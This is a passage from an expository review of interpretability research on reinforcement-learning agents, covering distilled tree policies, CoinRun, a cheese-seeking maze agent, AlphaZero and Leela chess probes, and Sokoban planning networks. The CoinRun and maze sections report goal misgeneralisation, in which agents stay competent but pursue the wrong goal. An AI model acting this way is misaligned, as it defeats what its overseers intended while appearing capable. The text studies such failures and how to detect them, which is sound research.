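A short tree is useful only if its tests refer to something people understand. A test such as "Is pixel 4,031 brighter than 0.6?" is easy to follow but explains very little. VIPER's Atari Pong tree therefore used a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the pixels on the screen. SCoBots and INTERPRETER relied on a tool that reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, which isn't possible for a robot with a camera.

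Some later work tries to remove this limitation. Delfosse and colleagues added errors to the object positions and made 5% of detections fail. Neural network agents that used these inputs learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) presents the first SCoBots that learn to detect objects without labelled examples. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that process both images and text so that people don't have to design the inputs.

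These methods still leave part of the agent opaque, because the object detector is itself a neural network. People can read how the agent uses an object's position, but not why the detector output that position. The list of objects may also be incomplete. An agent given only the listed objects can't learn when to surface in Seaquest if the list omits the oxygen gauge, or find its way through the maze in Ms. Pac-Man if the walls count as background.

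### Does a distilled tree explain the network?

If a company controls a machine with a neural network and shows a regulator a tree distilled from it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies. The tree may disagree with the network in some states, or reach the same actions by different tests. Because the two can disagree, proofs about the tree don't carry over to the network. In VIPER's toy Pong experiment, for example, Z3 found a case where the tree lost but the network it was distilled from did not, and Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network lost in other cases.

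The company can avoid the problem by using the tree to control the machine. The tree is then the policy, so how the teacher selected actions no longer matters. The tree may reproduce the teacher's faults, but people have a chance of finding them by reading the tree.

Some methods do without a teacher. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) describes an RL algorithm that learns a decision tree directly. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) trains a neural network, then translates it into a program instead of imitating it. The network consists of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, so a tree can test which units are active and then apply the right formula. Orfanos and Lelis report that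 the resulting programs are short and often much better than those from earlier search methods. The translation is practical only for small networks, because n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 32 for five units and more than a quadrillion for fifty.

People can still use a distilled tree as a source of hypotheses about a network. In Pong, the tree suggested that agents might depend on the opponent's paddle, and hiding the opponent confirmed this for separately trained networks that had learned from the screen. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps in the same way.

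### Which tasks allow a readable policy?

Readable policies have worked best on tasks with a few meaningful inputs. Ringer and Tokic compared trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the networks that taught them on ten tasks, including these six:

| Task | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous controls) | 236 | 262 |
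| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

In the last two tasks, the agent controls a simulated robot with several joints. INTERPRETER also failed on Walker2d and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but Kohler and colleagues report that it matched its teacher on HalfCheetah with only 64 nodes. Ringer and Tokic say they used the same distillation method, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A tree's performance relative to its teacher also depends on how good the teacher is. Ringer and Tokic's HalfCheetah tree scored higher than VIPER's, but its teacher scored more than twice as high as VIPER's teacher.

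In the largest comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. The simpler policies almost always matched the original networks' performance on classic control tasks such as CartPole, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. The averages include some very small policies, so they don't show that a readable policy must perform worse.

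The evidence from Atari games is mixed. INTERPRETER's 64-node programs matched or beat their teachers in six of eight games, but none matched the teacher in Tennis. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as neural networks in all nine games they tried. In Kangaroo, SCoBots scored 4,050 and networks 790, but the researchers had given the SCoBots an extra reward for approaching the goal. Networks scored 13,297 on an older version of the game software that doesn't randomly repeat the player's actions, and the researchers don't report SCoBot scores for that version.

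Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to write policies as code. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) does this for multiplayer games, keeping the most successful programs and having a language model improve them. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) apply similar searches to control tasks. *PolicyEvolve* reports a higher average win rate than the methods it was compared with, but those methods also rely on prompting language models, so the result doesn't show whether its programs can perform as well as neural networks.

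## The view that trained networks can be taken apart: video game, maze and chess agents

Readable policies don't yet match neural networks on many harder tasks, and people often want to understand an agent that already exists. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives both as reasons for studying a trained network as it stands.

Researchers who take this approach argue that only evidence from inside the network can show why an agent chose an action. Behaviour in familiar situations couldn't distinguish the table agent from the look-ahead agent in the corridor, so they examine a network's activations and use interventions to test what they find. Some search the network for a human concept, while others start with parts of the network and try to work out what each does.

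### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In 2020, researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, dodging enemies and buzzsaws, to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates its levels at random, so the network can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The network has no memory and computes a policy and a value estimate from one frame at a time. Only the coin gives a reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level.

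The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered this estimate. They used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations in one of its layers. If A is the list of activations for a frame and F is the function that computes the value estimate from them, the attribution of activation i is

Aᵢ × ∫ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αA) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In practice, they raised all the activations from zero to their actual values in ten steps, and at each step measured how sensitive the value estimate was to each activation. The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0), the estimate at the actual activations minus the estimate with all of them at zero. For example, if the estimate is 0.93 for the actual frame and 0.90 with every activation at zero, the attributions might be +0.05 for activations that respond to a coin and −0.02 for those that respond to a buzzsaw.

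The layer they studied has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations from one filter, each covering a different part of the picture. To have fewer things to look at, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as combinations of a few patterns. They then looked at the pieces of video that activated each pattern most strongly and gave the patterns labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Each pattern consisted mostly of a single channel.

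The agent failed to complete about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, so it drifted too far right and hit it. The network also sometimes detected things that weren't there. Its value estimate once rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin, and once fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent resembled a buzzsaw. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

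To test their labels, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen pattern. If a label was right, the edited agent should have collided with that object more often and otherwise played as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
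| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The specific effects of the edits are good evidence for the labels. Failures from enemies moving right also rose in the third row, perhaps because enemies can change direction. But the agent without the buzzsaw pattern hit far fewer buzzsaws than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the researchers had not found.

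They also noticed that they could interpret the network only if it had trained on many different levels. This led to their "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training environment is varied enough. They trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged whether the features made sense. Averaged over two networks and both judges, some of the results were:

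| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, it poses a problem for safety, because agents are most likely to learn the wrong cue when something never varies in training, and the features they learn then would be the hardest to interpret.

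### When the coin moves

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

This is goal misgeneralisation, the failure described earlier for an agent that learned to always go left in the corridor. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck or dies because it can't cope with the new situation. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised remains competent, so it could do more damage. The reward function was correct throughout training, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

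They also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. The "agent" explanation assumes that the policy pursues some reward function R, and averages over the possible ones:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward function. The "device" explanation averages in the same way over policies that need not have any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where a lower number means a more probable path. A policy that got lost after its starting position changed scored 72 and 69, so the definition correctly classified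 it as a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Varying the training levels more reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Krakovna and others repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in a new level.

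Langosco and colleagues examined the network's value estimates only after seeing this behaviour. Over 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference. An attribution map highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. These results suggested that the network assigned high value to being at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to go right, while the value estimate had learned to favour reaching the wall, so an explanation based only on the value estimate would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

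Internal analysis therefore helped explain this case of goal misgeneralisation but did not predict it. The 2020 CoinRun researchers came close when they pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could divide the credit between them in different ways. But they were explaining some odd attributions and didn't test what their agent would do if the coin moved. Safety researchers anticipated the problem by thinking about training, and Langosco and colleagues took the idea for a similar maze experiment from a 2020 Alignment Forum proposal.

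### A maze agent that tracks cheese

In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose one of these agents for *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* because they already knew that its goal misgeneralised. It had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and when the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

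They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. A simple statistical model predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps to the cheese, so nearby cheese seemed to attract the agent even when the route to it was long.

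The network has 3.5 million parameters. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the activations and found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action where the routes split changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects the agent.

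The most striking experiment involved a single number. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. To measure how well they could redirect it, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target and took the nth root, where n is the number of moves:

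score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A two-step path with step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

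They also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The researchers had not expected the second result, which shows that their understanding was incomplete.

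The evidence supports the claim that the 11 channels carry the cheese's position to the rest of the network. This is narrower than Mini and colleagues' description of the channels as representations of a goal, because an agent that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to know its position. They found that subtracting the cheese vector was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese, which fits the narrower claim. Their experiments don't show what makes the agent approach the cheese or how it weighs the cheese against the corner.

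### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Many concepts that matter for safety are more abstract than visible objects like cheese and buzzsaws. Chess provides a test with such concepts, for example whether a king is safe. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which outputs a policy and a value estimate, with a search that uses the network to explore possible lines of play. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network without the search.

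They defined a concept as any function c that assigns a number to a chess position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for such things as the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether one piece is attacking two others. Then they trained a probe for each concept at each layer. Given the layer's 16,384 activations, z, the probe estimates the concept as

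g(z) = w · z + b

For yes-or-no concepts, another function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ ( Σ |wᵢ| + |b| )

The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe uses only a few activations. For concepts with continuous values, McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on new positions by

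r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. For example, suppose a concept has the values 1, 2 and 3 in three positions and a probe estimates 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared differences from the average add up to 2, so r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board position, to find out what the network's own computation had added.

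The researchers probed the network at many points during a million steps of training. Probes could read few complex concepts at the start, and many became easier to read from about step 32,000. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, r² began to rise substantially after step 16,000 and was above 0.75 in the later layers from step 64,000. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly in this period. A separate analysis tried to predict the network's value estimate from human concepts. The pieces each side had left were the best predictors early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results.

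Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead, even though AlphaZero has a separate search for that purpose.

For some concepts, including threats, the probes were most accurate in early layers and less accurate in later ones. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, researchers who examine only the last hidden layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their DQN, could miss it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another chess network, with 270 million parameters. Accuracy for human concepts such as control of the centre fell from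 up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones.

### Presence and use

The main objection to probes is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. McGrath and colleagues raise this objection and say their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe may also detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

Interventions can answer this objection, as they did for the cheese channels, but they are harder in chess because the concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move because it is shielding its king from attack. Any change to the position that stops the opponent from capturing the queen also changes at least one other concept. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in play, where its output may be meaningless.

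Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, addressed the objection by strengthening concepts inside AlphaZero's network and checking the effect. They also looked for concepts that people might not have, rather than the usual human ones. Their algorithm searches for directions in the activations that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

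Four chess grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would play in such positions, and solved new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. This suggests that strong players can learn something from the concepts, but four people are too few to rule out that they had simply got used to this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also learned from example moves, so the study doesn't show that they acquired the same concepts that the network represents.

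### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to tell a look-ahead agent from one that relies on learned patterns. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. Like McGrath and colleagues, they removed the search and used only the policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network has 109 million parameters and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes them easier to relate to the board.

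Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which looking ahead would help, so from 900,000 online puzzles they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

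To test this, they used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations for one input with those for another. They altered each position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed greatly but the weaker network's changed little. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move fell, the original activations on that square had contained information Leela needed.

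They measured the fall in the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of the correct first move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends. Replacing the activations there reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

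They also looked at how the information reaches the first move. The network has 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head, in the twelfth layer, often passes information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends. The strength of each connection is a single number, and the network has about 1.5 million of these numbers. Setting the one for this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's 4,095 other connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

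Other heads pass information between squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and cut the connections that would let Leela compute that move's consequences, such as the check from the rook on h4. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while cutting connections in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

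Finally, a simple probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would end. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was not working out the moves itself. The probe is weaker evidence than the patching and the cut connections, which show that Leela uses the information.

Jenner and colleagues don't give a precise account of the algorithm, and they tested only one line of play in each position. The look-ahead agent in the corridor compares several lines, but an agent that looks ahead along one line doesn't necessarily do so. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network, Leela, can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, but that this varies greatly from position to position.

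Look-ahead may also fail to determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same tests on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. According to the paper's title, "learned priors", or general preferences among moves, override look-ahead. Researchers who find a mechanism in a network therefore can't assume that it always controls the network's behaviour.

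Leela is also not a typical RL agent. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned to imitate the output of an earlier version's search, so its training directly rewarded predicting what looking ahead would recommend. Researchers have also looked for look-ahead in agents that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free RL, where it would be more surprising.

### Selected examples, small networks and missing parts

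Critics can also object that researchers choose examples that suit their explanations. The 2020 CoinRun researchers describe their failure cases as "cherry-picked". Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their puzzles. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply ended on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the rest, so the mechanism they found may be partly specialised for sacrifices.

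The best reply is that the researchers tested their explanations on many more cases than they illustrate. The CoinRun researchers ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels, and Jenner and colleagues report averages over their whole set of puzzles. They selected the puzzles because they could look for a future move in Leela only if they knew which move to expect. They claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and a selected set of puzzles is enough to support that.

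The objection that the networks are small and their tasks simple is harder to answer. The CoinRun researchers designed their network to be easy to interpret, using five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, instead of the twelve in the design they started from. This concentrated the recognisable objects in one layer. They also hoped that more complex tasks would make networks easier to interpret, because such tasks tend to involve more varied training. The chess studies offer some support, since they found human concepts in much larger networks, but chess researchers could draw on centuries of theory for those concepts and check results against known correct moves. Researchers have since applied related methods, including sparse autoencoders, to far larger language models.

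The explanations also leave out parts of the networks they describe. The CoinRun network had other ways to detect buzzsaws, the maze agent had other ways to track cheese, and Leela probably uses more attention heads to look ahead than Jenner and colleagues identified. A partial explanation can show that a network contains and uses a mechanism, but not that it lacks one. If researchers removed every representation of an off-switch they had identified and the agent's behaviour didn't change, the agent might still represent the switch somewhere they hadn't looked.

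## Does a model-free agent plan? The Sokoban studies

Unlike Leela, a model-free agent has no search to imitate during training. Researchers have nevertheless found evidence that one such agent works out its moves in advance when it plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They first watched it play, then read and changed its activations, and finally examined the weights that produce them.

### A puzzle with mistakes that can't be undone

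In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck there. An early push can also block the only corridor to another box. A player who doesn't think ahead will therefore often make the level impossible to solve.

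For *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues randomly generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step. The researchers tested it on levels it had not trained on, so memorising solutions would not help.

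Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of layers with memory. Each layer stores its activations in grids with the same layout as the board, and updates each square mainly from the squares around it. Before every move, the network runs the whole stack several times, called "ticks", on the same picture. The memory carries over between ticks and between moves. Most later work concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks, so a signal can pass through nine layers of computation before the agent acts.

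Guez and colleagues tested for planning by an agent's behaviour, not by what happens inside it. They looked for three behaviours they would expect from a planner: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. A large ResNet, a common type of image network without memory, solved 96%, and I2A, an agent designed to simulate the future with a learned model, solved 84%. When the researchers trained DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.

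In a test of whether agents benefit from extra time, trained agents had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. DRC agents then did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels, while a network with an ordinary memory, which isn't laid out like the board, did not improve. A lack of improvement in the DRC would have been evidence against the idea that it works out a plan over time, but the improvement doesn't prove that it plans. Its memory might need a few steps to settle, whatever it computes, and good play on new levels could come from an elaborate set of learned rules of thumb.

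### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, even if it has no explicit model of the environment.

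The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map of the board. For every square, they defined two concepts: the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never. They could work out the correct values only after the agent had finished the level.

They then trained linear probes, like those in the chess studies, to predict these values. The smallest probes read only the 32 activations that one layer stores for the square in question. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases that it finds):

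F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, suppose the agent will push a box up from 16 squares. If a probe predicts "up" for 10 squares and 8 of those predictions are correct, its precision (P) is 0.8, its recall (R) is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Bush and colleagues averaged F1 over the five values because the agent never returns to most squares, so a probe could otherwise score well by always predicting "never".

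As a baseline, they trained probes of the same kind on the picture of the board instead of the activations. The table gives average F1 scores, calculated from their results for each value in the network's second layer:

| Concept | What the probe reads | From the activations | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next move onto the square | 1 square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next move onto the square | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
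| Next push of a box off the square | 1 square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of a single square reveal little about its future. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the difference is still large. Adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the probes that read activations, so the network seems to store information about each square's future at that square.

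Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the agent stored its plan as an ordered list of actions, up to ten steps ahead. These probes took a whole layer as input but did only modestly better than the baseline, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar map in another DRC(3,3) network, which they trained by closely following the original method. On hard levels, where greedy play fails, their probes had F1 scores of 0.86 for box pushes and 0.72 for the agent's own movements. The box-push probe could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

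### How the plan develops, and why the agent paces

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, and they read its map after each of the 15 ticks. The map became a more accurate prediction of what the agent would later do. In the individual levels they examined, paths on the map tended to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, until they met.

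In one level, the first path led a box down a short corridor to a target, but pushing it that way would have shut the agent out of the rest of the level. A few ticks later, the path followed a longer route. In another level, two boxes had paths to the same target until one path moved to a different target. These cases suggest that the network detects bad plans and corrects them. But the researchers designed the levels by hand and chose which ones to show, so the examples don't measure how often this happens.

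Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels the agent could solve only with the extra time, it normally pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time seems to help by letting the plan develop before the agent makes an irreversible move.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes gave itself extra time by walking in a loop and returning to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. On medium-difficulty levels, they recorded 13,702 of these loops, most of which began within the first five steps.

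Several tests support the view that the agent paces in loops to gain time to plan. On hard levels, the F1 score of the plan was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, so loops tended to start when the plan was poor. The score then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 outside them. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as in the original run for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

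They also trained new agents that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited, while the total number of steps they spent looping or waiting stayed roughly constant. Some loops may still be accidents, but in most cases an observer who saw only the agent's movements would probably have mistaken useful behaviour for a fault.

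### Changing the plan to change the route

To test whether the agent uses its map, Bush and colleagues made 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short route.

The researchers changed the map by adding the probe's weights for a chosen value, w, to the activations at a square, g:

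g′ = g + w

They added "never" along the short route and an arrow pointing along the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size. The success rates were:

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
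|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results show that the map influences the agent's choices. If it were only a by-product of some other process, the agent would have kept to the short route. A control is necessary because random changes also sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on thousands of positions from hard levels. They tried to change the direction of a single move, using a method that sets the strength of the change more precisely. They could redirect a box as intended in 49% of cases, and in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5%. Much of the difference arose because the agent tended not to carry out changes that would have left a box stuck. This suggests that the network computes something about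 irreversible positions, which Krakovna wanted researchers to look for, but the study did not isolate a representation of them.

Changing the map of the agent's own movements worked in only 7% of cases in the hard levels, or 21% by the more generous count, compared with over 90% in the designed levels. The same group later found that this map matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which probably explains the difference. The designed levels tested exactly that situation, while the hard levels mixed it with pushing.

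### The weights that build a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 2024 network in more detail and found that they could read most of the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it in a particular direction. Ten others do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels".

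Some path channels mainly cover the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The direction of the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then moves to a short-term one.

To check these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

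They then studied the kernels between path channels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that sets how much the values on a square and its neighbours in one channel contribute to another channel, or to the same channel at the next tick. These kernels encoded simple rules for building paths.

Suppose a box is in the top-left corner of an open area of 3 × 3 squares and its target is in the bottom-right corner. The agent has room to walk around the outside. There are two routes with only one turn, and the arrows show the pushes they require:

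| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: ↓ or → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| Row 3 | → | → | Target |

The network builds and chooses between the routes as follows:

1. **Starting the paths.** Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate "down" and "right" at the box. They also activate "right" in row 3, column 2, and "down" in row 2, column 3, because a push from either square would bring the box to the target.
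2. **Extending them.** Other kernels copy each arrow to the next square in the same direction. "Down" spreads from the box to row 2, and "right" spreads to column 2. A matching set of kernels works backwards from the target, adding "right" in row 3, column 1, and "down" in row 1, column 3.
3. **Turning.** Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction to another, such as from "down" in column 1 to "right" in row 3. Because they are weaker, paths usually go straight until something stops them. Negative contributions at walls and targets prevent the paths from running on.
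4. **Choosing.** Both routes are now complete, but the box can't go down and right at once. Kernels between the short-term channels make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others on the same square.

The last step works even if the two directions start out equal. Suppose both have the value 1 at the box, and each round of computation updates them by these rules, with invented weights:

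new down = 1.6 × down − 0.5 × right

new right = 1.5 × right − 0.5 × down

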